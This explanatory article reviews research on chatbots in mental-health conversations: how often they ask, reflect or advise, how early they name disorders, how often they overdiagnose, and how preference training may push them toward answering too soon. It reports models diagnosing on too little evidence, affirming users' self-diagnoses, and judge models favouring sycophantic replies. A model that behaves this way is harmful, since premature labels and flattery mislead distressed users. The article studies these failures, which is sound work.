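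Models that led their own sessions asked fewer questions and reflected much more, though they still asked more questions than the human therapists. They also offered about four times as many interpretations. An interpretation is the therapist's own hypothesis about why a client feels or acts in some way, and like advice, it can come too early.

Skill building fell from 7.6% to 0.3%. It usually takes several remarks in a row, and the models would continue an exercise that a human therapist had begun but hardly ever began one themselves. The lower figure is a better guide to what chatbot users would get, since they have no human therapist to start the exercise.

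The model-led sessions also contain examples of hurried planning. Within about a sixth of one session, GLM suggested a ten-minute sketch, asked when the client could fit it in, asked what else would help the client physically, and then asked which day would suit for a phone call to the doctor. In two quoted sessions led by humans, the therapist made a plan, went back to other matters for 55 to 60 turns, and planned again near the end. Baldo and colleagues describe the models' habit as an "anxiety to take action". They picked these examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

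### Offering the moves as tools

Baldo and colleagues also tried to make the models behave more like human therapists. Current models can call functions, known as tools, while they work; web search is one example. The researchers turned each move into a tool and required the model to call at least one before every reply. The tool returned brief instructions. For inquiry, these included asking one question at a time and starting from a specific moment.

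The difference between the model's and the human therapists' use of each move averaged 7.8 percentage points without help and 4.2 with the tools. Putting the same list of moves and descriptions in the system prompt instead reduced the average only to 7.3. The tools helped GPT-5.6 Terra most (from 9.3 to 2.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 least (from 9.5 to 7.5).

Having to choose a move before writing may stop a model from asking yet another question by habit. The instructions the tools returned may also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The tools had much less effect when the models led the session, which is how people use them. Inquiry fell from 64% to 44% of remarks when models continued a human session, but only from 46% to 43% when they led. Skill building in the sessions they led rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still far below the human rate.

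A model that differs less from human therapists isn't necessarily better for the client, because it could make each type of move as often as they do and still make it at the wrong time. Baldo and colleagues say that they describe what models do without judging how good it is.

### A session with both faults

Suppose a woman writes that she has started to dread Sundays, when she drives to her mother's house and cries in the car before going in. The chatbot replies with shared understanding followed by inquiry: "That sounds painful. How long are your visits?" She answers that they last about four hours, and that she does the shopping and sorts her mother's pills.

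The chatbot asks, "What if you had the shopping delivered and stayed for two hours? Which Sunday could you start?" Although these are questions, they are action planning because they propose a step and ask her to set a date. She says maybe next week. The chatbot then asks, "What might get in the way? And how does your mother react when you leave early?" Baldo and colleagues count questions about obstacles as inquiry.

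The exchange now has six messages, three from each side. The chatbot has asked five questions, and two of its three messages (67%) contain inquiry, compared with 27% of the human therapists' messages. It also gave advice in its second message without asking why she cries. Perhaps her mother has begun to call her by the name of a sister who died. Shorter visits would do little about that, and she may now be too embarrassed to bring it up because she has half agreed to the plan.

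Fonseca's judge would probably count one case of premature problem-solving here and none of rushing past emotion, because the chatbot said the situation sounded painful. Baldo's judge would report an unusually inquisitive therapist, and both judges would be right. The percentages measure how often a move occurs, not when, so they would stay the same if the chatbot's second and third messages were swapped. "How long are your visits?" also counts the same as "What goes through your mind in the car?", though the second question would have been far more useful.

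### Why the models behaved so differently

Different measures explain how both findings can be true, but not why one team's models wrote brief questions and the other's wrote replies of around 300 words or more. The system prompt is probably much of the reason. Baldo and colleagues limited the models to two sentences per message and told them to do only one thing in each: ask a question, reflect, or propose a focus. The prompt also allows a single question with no preamble. It does not mention teaching as an option, and two sentences leave little room to explain a breathing exercise.

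Jha and colleagues found nearly the opposite after giving models nearly the opposite instruction. Their prompt explained motivational interviewing at length and told models to ask a question if one was needed, but not "for the sake of it". Ten models rewrote the therapist's side of 96 specially written transcripts, and the best three did the same for the 34 real sessions. In the real sessions, the psychiatrist made 1.2 reflections for each question, while the three models each made at least 2.8. In the specially written transcripts, the raters never found a model doing anything that motivational interviewing rules out, such as confronting clients or persuading them without permission.

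The models did well, but the results have limits. The clients' lines were fixed, so a badly judged reply could not derail the session. One of the two raters had also written the human therapist's lines in the 96 transcripts and might have recognised her own work, although the researchers concealed who had written what. Still, the benchmark makes it hard to argue that models inevitably advise too early, or inevitably ask too much.

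The prompt is not the whole explanation, because the models in the dementia study all had minimal prompts and still differed widely. The judge classed Claude's replies as questions nearly four times as often as it classed them as reflections. In five of Mistral's seven conversations, it classed no reply as a question. Mistral also gave by far the most premature advice. No model appears in both August papers, and the models in Baldo's paper are generally newer, so some of the difference may be due to the models themselves.

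Comparing chatbots' typed replies with therapists' speech makes the therapists seem to ask less than they do. Therapists often say "okay" and "mm-hm", which a chatbot has little reason to type, and Baldo's judge was told to count a lone "okay" as shared understanding. Each one raises the therapists' score for reflection and lowers the share of their remarks that are questions. The scoring system that Jha and colleagues used has the opposite bias because it gives no credit for "yeah". Their psychiatrist, whose median remark was seven words long, therefore looked less reflective than models that wrote 27 to 46 words at a time. They concede that the models' advantage may partly be an artefact of the scoring.

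The two sets of clients also needed different things. The caregivers were strangers seeking help on the day of a diagnosis. Guidance on crisis support puts listening and calming before solutions, so advice in the first few replies is likely to count as premature. Baldo's models were supposed to be continuing a course of therapy and had notes on the client's earlier sessions and homework, so they had more reason to make suggestions and less need to ask so many questions. But the simulated clients were told to send at least 40 messages and to raise a new worry whenever the conversation slowed, which gave the models more to ask about.

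Who leads the session also explains part of the difference. The models in the dementia study led every conversation, so the fair comparison is with Baldo's 46% for inquiry, not the 64%. The prompt and the choice of model probably matter more, but nobody has done the easy test of running the same models with both prompts and the same clients. Baldo and colleagues suggest that assistant training makes models ask so many questions, while Chiu and colleagues blamed similar training for too much advice.

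### Who is asking

Even without a system prompt, models change their advice depending on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited 41 models using 19 short case descriptions, each written as a clinician's note about a patient, a relative's account, and the person's own hasty message. Every version ended with a request such as "What would you recommend for me?" The researchers collected 35,055 replies and used an LLM judge to list the treatments in them. The judge agreed with human coders on whether a reply advised against a treatment about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

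The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of replies to relatives and patients, but in only 66% of replies to clinicians. The human coders often disagreed about whether a reply contained this advice, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference appeared in all 41 models.

The contrast was larger for lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When asked about medication, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79%. Patients could therefore usually learn about the drug if they knew to ask about medication. The models gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians, but in only 4 of 265 to relatives and patients.

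The audit shows how much advice models offer in reply to a few sentences, but not how often they give unwanted advice, because every message asked for a recommendation. In reply to the open question, they recommended an average of 11.8 treatments or other resources. They recommended fewer when little seemed necessary, averaging 1.6 for a person under ordinary stress and 5.0 for someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. But they could be less restrained when asked a narrower question. They recommended the meditation app Headspace to the stressed person in 6.5% of replies to the open question, but in 84% when the message asked about apps.

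The audit doesn't quite establish that models are franker with clinicians because they are clinicians. The clinician's version included the diagnosis in all 17 cases where there was a disorder, whereas the relative's version included it in six and the patient's in seven. The models may have been less frank with patients and relatives partly because those versions often lacked a diagnosis.

If so, they had good reason. They rated lisdexamfetamine a good choice for binge-eating disorder but a bad one for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. Someone who writes that they can't stop eating once they start could have binge-eating disorder, bulimia or something else. A chatbot would need to ask more questions before it could safely suggest the drug. The audit did not record whether the models asked any.

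## How soon do chatbots name a disorder?

A chatbot sometimes names a disorder in its first reply. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, sent eight models one-line statements such as "I've been tossing and turning in bed", and a team member with training in psychology read 336 of the replies. The models diagnosed the user in 23.5% of these replies on average, with rates from 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google.

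About a quarter of the statements mentioned no symptom (e.g. "I've been sleeping well"). If none of those led to a diagnosis, the diagnosis rate for the rest was about 31%. One sentence about sleep or nerves can't show that someone meets the criteria for a disorder, so all of these diagnoses were premature.

The figures are rough because each model's rate is based on 42 replies, which only one person checked for diagnoses. Six of the eight models were also much smaller than those behind the popular chatbots. Benson and colleagues defined diagnosis broadly, as any direct suggestion that the user may have a clinical condition, so "You may have an anxiety disorder" counts but "you may be feeling anxious" does not. The therapists who disagreed about whether "symptoms of social anxiety" was a diagnosis would probably have disagreed about some of these replies too.

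### What one question can change

Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot that they feel low and sleep badly. The chatbot could ask, "Have you ever had several days when you felt unusually high and hardly needed sleep?" The table uses invented numbers to show what is wrong with these people and how they would answer.

| Cause | People | Would say yes | Would say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 45 | 3 | 42 |
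| Bipolar disorder, in a low phase | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Alcohol, a medicine or a thyroid problem | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| No disorder (grief, a new baby, a bad month) | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 83 |

Depression is the best single guess, but a chatbot that always guessed it would be wrong about 55 of the 100 people. Of the 17 who say yes, 12 have bipolar disorder, so a yes raises the probability of bipolar disorder from 15% to 71% and lowers the probability of depression from 45% to 18%.

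Bayes' rule shows where the change comes from. Before the question, the odds of bipolar disorder are 15 to 85. People with the disorder say yes 80% of the time (12 of 15), and everyone else does so about 5.9% of the time (5 of 85). Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two rates gives the new odds:

(15 / 85) × (0.80 / 0.059) ≈ 2.4, or 12 to 5

A "no" changes the probabilities much less. It raises the probability of depression only from 45% to 51%, because people who are grieving or drinking too much also say no. The chatbot would still need to ask about alcohol, medicines, recent events and how long the trouble has lasted.

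If the chatbot named the most likely cause after this one question, it would be right about 54 people instead of 45. That is a modest gain, but it includes the 12 people for whom an antidepressant on its own could set off mania. The man who wakes at four would also answer yes, because he once spent a week sleeping three hours a night.

Models often choose one disorder when a patient's account fits two. Song, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *MentalBench*, generated 24,750 written cases from diagnostic rules that psychiatrists had checked, and offered four possible disorders for each. In some cases the account fits two disorders, such as major depression and bipolar II disorder, and the right answer is to keep both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 15.0% of these right and GPT-5.1 got 22.5%. When the account included a detail that decided between the two, they scored 74.8% and 70.3%. Qwen 3 8B, a much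 smaller model, scored 55.4% on the cases that fit two disorders but only 2.5% on those with a deciding detail, which suggests that it kept two disorders whatever the evidence.

*MentalBench* also rewards some early diagnoses. In its simpler self-reports, the patient mentions too few symptoms to meet the criteria (for depression, three instead of five), yet a model earns the point by naming the disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both scored above 90% on these. Models choose from four options, so picking the most likely disorder is reasonable on the test, but it would be a poor way to answer a person who had mentioned only three symptoms.

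### Hospital notes, one section at a time

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a more direct test of timing. The test uses 1,048 anonymised notes on adult patients at a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. The researchers divided each note into up to five sections, in roughly the order a hospital gathers information: symptoms on admission, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, the psychologist's tests, and other relevant conditions such as epilepsy.

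Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first provided enough information. A senior psychiatrist settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases, and where both thought it was, they chose exactly the same diagnosis 79.9% of the time. Their task was easier than that of the clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials, because both read the same text.

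Nine models then read the notes one section at a time, and an LLM judge sorted each reply into one of three actions. The model could diagnose, which ended the case; clarify, by asking for specific information, and then receive the next section; or abstain, by declining to diagnose because the information was insufficient. The model should have clarified until it reached the section at which the psychiatrists thought there was enough information, and then diagnosed. If the whole note did not contain enough, it should have abstained at the end.

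One sample note opens with a middle-aged woman who arrived as an emergency, agitated, hallucinating and convinced that others meant to harm her. The next section adds that she had a psychiatric history and had stopped her treatment. A model that answered "schizophrenia" after the opening section would have done so without this information.

With the simplest prompt, most diagnoses came too early. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for more information at the first stage in over half of the cases that required it, but GPT-5.4 did so in only about a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42, a small medical model, did so in fewer than 10%. The prompt told the models to "provide a psychiatric diagnosis", although it added that more information might follow. A model that diagnosed immediately was following this instruction, so the results are a poor guide to how chatbots respond when a user merely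 mentions a symptom.

### Permission to abstain

In a fairer test, the models read the whole note and were instructed to abstain unless it contained enough information for a diagnosis. Most of them still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had judged insufficient. The table gives average percentages for the four models that Presacan and colleagues ran five times. The last column counts a diagnosis as right if it falls in the correct category of the International Classification of Diseases, such as "depressive episode", even if the severity is wrong.

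| Model | Diagnosed despite an insufficient note | Abstained despite a sufficient note | Diagnoses in the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 14.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.0 | 20.7 | 47.7 |
| Med42 8B | 91.6 | 4.8 | 40.5 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 |

Mistral declined to diagnose on 76% of the insufficient notes but also on 58% of the sufficient ones, so an abstention was weak evidence that a note was insufficient. GPT-5.4 abstained far less often, on 30% of the insufficient notes and 14.5% of the sufficient ones. Because sufficient notes were about ten times as common, roughly five in six of its abstentions were still on notes that the psychiatrists considered adequate.

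Only 9% of the notes, about 95, had too little information for a diagnosis, and GPT-5.4 gave one for 70% of them. With so few notes, that rate could easily be off by nine points in either direction, but even 61% would support the main finding that the model usually diagnosed when it should have abstained.

Presacan and colleagues also tried a cautious prompt with the notes that arrived in sections, instructing the models to diagnose only on reliable evidence and to ask for whatever was missing. Premature diagnoses fell substantially and more diagnoses came on time, but in many cases the model never gave a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rarely asked for more information under the plain prompt, but under the cautious one it abstained on about 71% of the notes that were sufficient for a diagnosis. Letting it reason for longer made no consistent difference.

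Both errors are harmful in a hospital. A chatbot that won't diagnose probably does its user less harm, as long as the user can see a clinician and the chatbot explains what the clinician should check.

The judge's rules could lead it to count too many premature diagnoses or too few. "Provisional diagnosis of depression" and "unspecified depressive disorder" both count as diagnoses, although clinicians use these labels to record that they are unsure. "This could be depression or bipolar disorder" does not count. Some replies classed as premature may therefore have been properly tentative. However, a reply that names a disorder and also asks a specific question counts as clarifying, even though it still gives the user a label.

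The psychiatrists' labels are lenient too. The psychiatrists decided which section was sufficient after reading the whole note, and hindsight may have made the early sections look clearer than they would have at the time.

The notes also differ from chats. They describe hospital patients in a psychiatrist's vocabulary, and the researchers chose the longest ones available. Almost all such patients have some disorder, whereas someone who tells a chatbot about a bad month may have none. Models that requested more information received the next section regardless of what they requested, so Safe-Psych measures whether models request information but not the quality of their questions.

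### The same cases with the question moved

In Safe-Psych, on-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones. Waiting may have helped, but the two groups also contained different cases. For example, a model that always diagnoses after the first section is on time only when that section was enough for the psychiatrists to make a diagnosis, and patients in these cases are probably the easiest to diagnose.

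Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, avoided this problem by using the same cases twice. They revealed 1,035 general medicine cases, mostly exam questions, piece by piece to 11 models. In one version, the models saw the question and the possible answers at the start and were told to wait until they had enough information. In the other, the question came last.

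When the question came first, the models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the question came last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to wait longer, and its accuracy fell less, from 91.2% to 87.7%. Med42 70B answered 99.9% of the cases before seeing any facts about the patient, although GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this.

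Models often corrected an early mistake if the case continued. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of those cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. This is encouraging for long conversations, but a chatbot user may leave after the first answer or stop mentioning anything that doesn't fit it.

Some facts also seemed to trigger an answer. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the laboratory results in 75.0% of cases when those results came early, but in only 13.9% when they came in the middle. People rarely share laboratory results when they talk to a chatbot about their mood, but a striking symptom such as hearing voices might have a similar effect, though Fang and colleagues did not test this.

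### Models that are told to interview

GPT-5.4 seldom asked for more information in Safe-Psych, but it asks many questions when its task is to conduct an interview. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five models played a doctor interviewing 345 simulated patients, covering 23 disorders. Each patient began with one complaint and revealed another fact only if the doctor asked about it. The doctor could stop and diagnose at any point, up to a limit of 20 turns.

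When GPT-5.6 Terra played the patients, GPT-5.4 gave its diagnosis after an average of 15.1 answers, Claude Sonnet 5 after 8.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash after 7.3. All three were right in 71% to 76% of cases, so GPT-5.4's extra questions did not make it noticeably more accurate. The two older open models were right in only 41% and 46% of cases, although one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, asked the most questions.

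The stronger models still gave diagnoses after collecting, on average, only 67% to 73% of the evidence that the diagnostic manual requires for them. They also ruled out alternatives too soon. After every answer, the three models listed the disorders they were still considering. These lists contained only 59% to 65% of the disorders that the evidence so far had not excluded.

That comparison is probably too strict, because a sensible clinician also ignores some remote possibilities. Two psychiatrists rated a sample of the lists, and their ratings correlated only moderately (0.43) with the researchers' main score. Every simulated patient had a disorder, so the study did not test whether the models would name a disorder when there was none.

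*DIPSY* shows that GPT-5.4 can conduct a long interview when that is its task, so it is hard to blame early diagnosis on an inability to ask questions. But a person who mentions low mood to a chatbot has not asked it to conduct an interview.

### More diagnoses than disorders

Chatbots can overdiagnose even when they have all the facts. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave three models complete case descriptions from a psychiatric casebook and asked for the diagnoses. GPT-4o, the best of the three, found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value).

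The researchers then turned expert decision trees into a series of yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. This raised the share of correct diagnoses to 65.3%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, to 70.9%. In *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), Sarma says that diagnosing from a written case is much easier than diagnosing a real patient, and he would expect the models to do much worse in practice.

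Newer models overdiagnose less. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 106 cases for which the casebook gives 163 diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 257 diagnoses, 133 of them wrong. OpenAI's o3-pro, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers), gave 183, 48 of them wrong.

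The researchers also showed the model each pair of its own diagnoses and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other. This check cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong diagnoses from 133 to 79, but also removed three correct ones. It can't remove a diagnosis that stands alone, so it wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot had wrongly diagnosed with only depression.

One of the 106 cases described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed that person with something. But the prompt stated that each patient had "one or more" diagnoses, so this case is a poor test of whether the models can recognise someone who is well. That ability matters a great deal in a chat. If a quarter of the people who report low mood have no disorder, as in the invented example, a model that always finds one will misdiagnose that quarter.

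### People who diagnose themselves

Some users ask chatbots for a diagnosis. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, a 22-year-old woman reported asking it to "perform a diagnosis based on the symptoms I am experiencing". Others wanted to know whether their feelings were normal. In a survey about health in general, *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, 29.9% of respondents were likely to use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves and 45.7% were unlikely to.

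Chatbots may help such users less than their test scores suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with one of three models or a source of their own choice. When the researchers tested the models alone, they identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used other sources. The scenarios came from general medicine, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. But the gap is large, and the researchers attribute it to the interaction between people and models, which fits Cohen's point that a chatbot's answer depends on what the user thinks to type.

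There is little research on psychiatric self-diagnosis, and most of it doesn't measure how soon a chatbot names a disorder. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compares models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts of personality disorders. The models recognised borderline personality disorder in 97.9% of the accounts where it was present, compared with 66.7% for the professionals, but they also tended to diagnose it where it was absent. Narcissistic personality disorder made up only 1.5% of the models' diagnoses, compared with 14% of the professionals'. The accounts were fixed texts, so neither the models nor the professionals could ask the writers questions.

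Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, adapted symptom descriptions from an ADHD forum on Reddit and gave them to GPT-4o to test whether it associated each one with women or men. They didn't ask whether the writer had ADHD, so their work can't show how quickly a chatbot would agree that someone has the disorder.

A chatbot might agree too quickly that a user has a disorder, because chatbots tend to affirm what users already believe. People who suspect they have a disorder also tend to notice whatever supports the idea. The result can be a "one-person echo chamber", in which users hear their own guess repeated and take it for an outside opinion.

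A user who opens with "Do I have ADHD?" also puts the chatbot in much the same position as the models that were given Fang's question first, and suggests the answer. The user will probably then list current problems, such as losing keys and missing deadlines. But the diagnostic manual requires that several symptoms were present before age 12. A chatbot that says yes without asking about childhood lacks the information to tell whether the user meets the criteria, even if the current problems fit.

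## Why would training a helpful assistant produce early advice?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that point it is not yet an assistant and can only continue the text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama model with only this training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

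Language models are trained further to reply helpfully, and the usual explanation of early advice is that this training also teaches them to give advice too soon. Chiu and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4, because the training rewards the immediate next reply and the people who judge replies lack relevant expertise. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly outside therapy.

### How a model learns from comparisons

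The further training usually has three stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, raters (people or other models) pick the better of two replies to the same message, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one form of this. Developers then train many current models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

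Each stage of training could plausibly encourage early advice. Most examples in instruction tuning go straight from request to answer. Raters who compare single replies can't see what the user would have said if the model had asked a question. The mathematics problems used in training normally contain everything needed to solve them, so a model gains nothing by asking for more information.

To learn from comparisons, developers usually assume that every reply has a reward, a single number for how good it is. The difference between two rewards determines how often one reply beats the other:

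P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. As A's reward rises further above the other reply's, the chance that A wins approaches 100%.

Here is an invented example. The man who wakes at four tells a chatbot that he has slept badly since his promotion. Reply A lists ways to sleep better, and reply B asks, "What are the nights like?" Of 100 raters, 70 choose A. Solving the formula for the gap gives:

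r_A − r_B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

That is a modest gap, but training can magnify it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, use a popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It treats the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and a smaller β allows more drift. If training fits the raters' choices exactly, then:

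new odds of advising = old odds × e^(0.85 / β)

A model that started out advising and asking equally often would end up advising 84% of the time with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it would advise more than 99.9% of the time, and the 30 raters who liked the question would have almost no influence on what the man reads. Real training covers many prompts at once and rarely fits any of them exactly, so these figures show only the direction and possible size of the effect.

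Now suppose the raters read both conversations after three more turns. In the one that began with a list of tips, the man and the model are discussing coffee, which he gave up last year. The question has led him to talk about the lunches he eats alone, and 65 of the 100 raters prefer that conversation. The gap is now ln(0.35 / 0.65), or about −0.62, so the same method would teach the model to ask.

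### Do raters prefer advice to questions?

The 70% is invented, and the real figure matters a good deal. The nearest evidence is in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which searched UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons between replies that many developers have used. It found questions in 13.8% of the winning replies and 18.4% of the losing ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of each pair, the reply without a question won about 58% of the pairs in which only one reply had a question, which is a real preference but a milder one than in the example.

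The search counted any question, including a closing "Would you like more detail?", and most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with distress. UltraFeedback's raters were also GPT-4-class models rather than people, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), such judges favoured sycophantic replies roughly 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people did so about half the time.

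There is better evidence that people distinguish between a reply that appeals now and one that helps later. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked 159 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies to personal problems posted online, once by what the poster would want now and once by what would help the poster in the longer term. One specially trained model beat the standard version 49.5% of the time on the first ranking and 56.3% on the second. A developer who collected only the first ranking would have seen no reason to prefer the new model.

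The raters were predicting what would help strangers, and nobody followed up with those strangers. The raters also judged the new model's replies somewhat more likely to do harm. The study did not compare advice with questions, so the claim that raters prefer advice in a first reply to a distressed person is still an inference.

### The same model at different stages of training

The most direct test of the mechanism is to measure one model's behaviour as training proceeds. Shaikh and colleagues did this with emotional support conversations, though they measured grounding acts instead of advice. Grounding acts are remarks that build or check a shared understanding. A clarifying question checks what the person meant, a follow-up question asks for more, and an acknowledgement ("I see") shows that the listener has understood.

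In one study, researchers took 100 typed conversations in which one person recruited online for small tasks sought support from another, and had models write the helper's next message at each point. GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 10.8% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for the human helpers. It never asked a clarifying question. In one conversation, the person seeking support was leaving for a new job and felt sad because friends at work were upset about it. The human helper asked, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 sympathised and began reminding the person what it was okay to do.

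The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten copies during instruction tuning and ten more during preference optimisation on UltraFeedback. They measured how well each copy's grounding acts matched the human helper's, using kappa to correct for chance agreement. Instruction tuning had no detectable effect on the match, but preference optimisation steadily worsened it. The correlation between the amount of preference optimisation and the match averaged −0.79.

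This is the best experimental support for the mechanism, because UltraFeedback covers general requests and the damage appeared in emotional support. But the evidence that the model got worse at choosing when to ask questions is much clearer than the evidence that it asked fewer. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, a drop that could be chance, and acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. With DPO, grounding acts became 12.1% less frequent on average and the match with human helpers fell by 42.5%.

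These results are from 2023, and the models were small even then. A newer comparison by Kumar and colleagues makes the pattern less clear. They gave 1,652 requests for advice to four versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release a version from each stage of training. An LLM judge sorted the replies into five general approaches, and the table shows two of them.

| Stage | Comforting, and respects the person's own judgement (%) | Neutral and practical (%) |
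|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 26.9 | 21.8 |
| After instruction tuning | 70.2 | 6.9 |
| After preference optimisation | 78.2 | 5.1 |
| Final version | 74.0 | 7.3 |

Neutral practical replies became rarer with assistant training, though they should have become more common if that training mainly taught a model to solve problems. Most of the change came with instruction tuning, the stage that made no difference in Shaikh's experiment. Two other judges' ratings also showed the rise in comforting replies, but only a small fall in practical ones (from 15.5% to 12.8%, and from 21.7% to 17.9%).

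The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a reply that sympathises for two sentences and then lists six tips would probably count as comforting. Therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues complained about this pattern. Kumar and colleagues also caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage, partly because the earliest version needed a different prompt format.

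Kumar's test examined only first replies, so it can't show when in a conversation a model starts giving advice. No published study appears to have compared a model before and after assistant training to see how soon each version advises a person in distress. This experiment would be fairly cheap to run with open models such as Olmo.

### Judging a question by where it leads

Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters who see only a single turn of a conversation prefer "complete but presumptuous answers" to clarifying questions. They call this speculation, but they tested a remedy for it by judging each question by the answer it eventually produces.

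The researchers gave three small models factual questions, many of them ambiguous. A question about football, for example, could be about either of two sports. If the model asked what the user meant, a simulated user answered and the model replied again. Training then favoured the first reply that led to the most users getting the answer they expected, and favoured a direct answer if there was a tie.

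The three models had already learned from examples of both asking and answering. Before the new training, they asked for clarification 12%, 40% and 43% of the time, and afterwards 56%, 57% and 61%. Their answers also improved, though only slightly for one model. In a second test, the models always asked a question. Choosing the better question by the final answer scored four to six points higher than choosing it with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

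Rewarding later results can therefore make a model ask more and better questions. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding single replies makes a model ask less, because it included no ask-or-answer models trained that way for comparison. Also, answers to factual questions can be checked against an answer key, while a therapist may need weeks to find out whether a question was worth asking.

*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards designed for therapeutic conversation. The model frequently responded to people with open questions instead of direct advice, for example when they were grieving. Whether reinforcement learning pushes models towards advice therefore depends largely on what developers reward.

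General-purpose reward models may be poor judges of counselling. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each six sessions long. A reward model must choose between the counsellor's original reply and one with a subtle fault, such as not listening. In a sample of 200 pairs, three licensed practitioners each chose the original at least 86% of the time, so the task has fairly clear answers. Existing reward models generalised poorly to this task and showed weaknesses that earlier tests, built on short exchanges, had not revealed. A company that trained a chatbot with one of these models could reinforce the wrong replies without noticing.

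### Answering before the facts are in

Chatbots often answer early outside emotional conversations too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks such as writing code and solving word problems into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message would give three hours, but the right answer is five.

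Across 15 models and six tasks, performance fell by 39% on average when the models received a task over several turns instead of all at once. Models that received the same pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the drop came mostly from spreading the facts over several turns rather than from splitting them up.

In coding and mathematics, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. Some of that difference may be due to how hard the problems were, since the researchers didn't control when the models answered. In the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer straight away, so there were too few late answers to compare.

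The models also tended to build on their first attempts instead of discarding them. Even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete request. Similarly, once the chatbot has suggested shorter visits to the woman who dreads Sundays, its later replies may refine the schedule, even if she goes on to say that her mother calls her by a dead sister's name.

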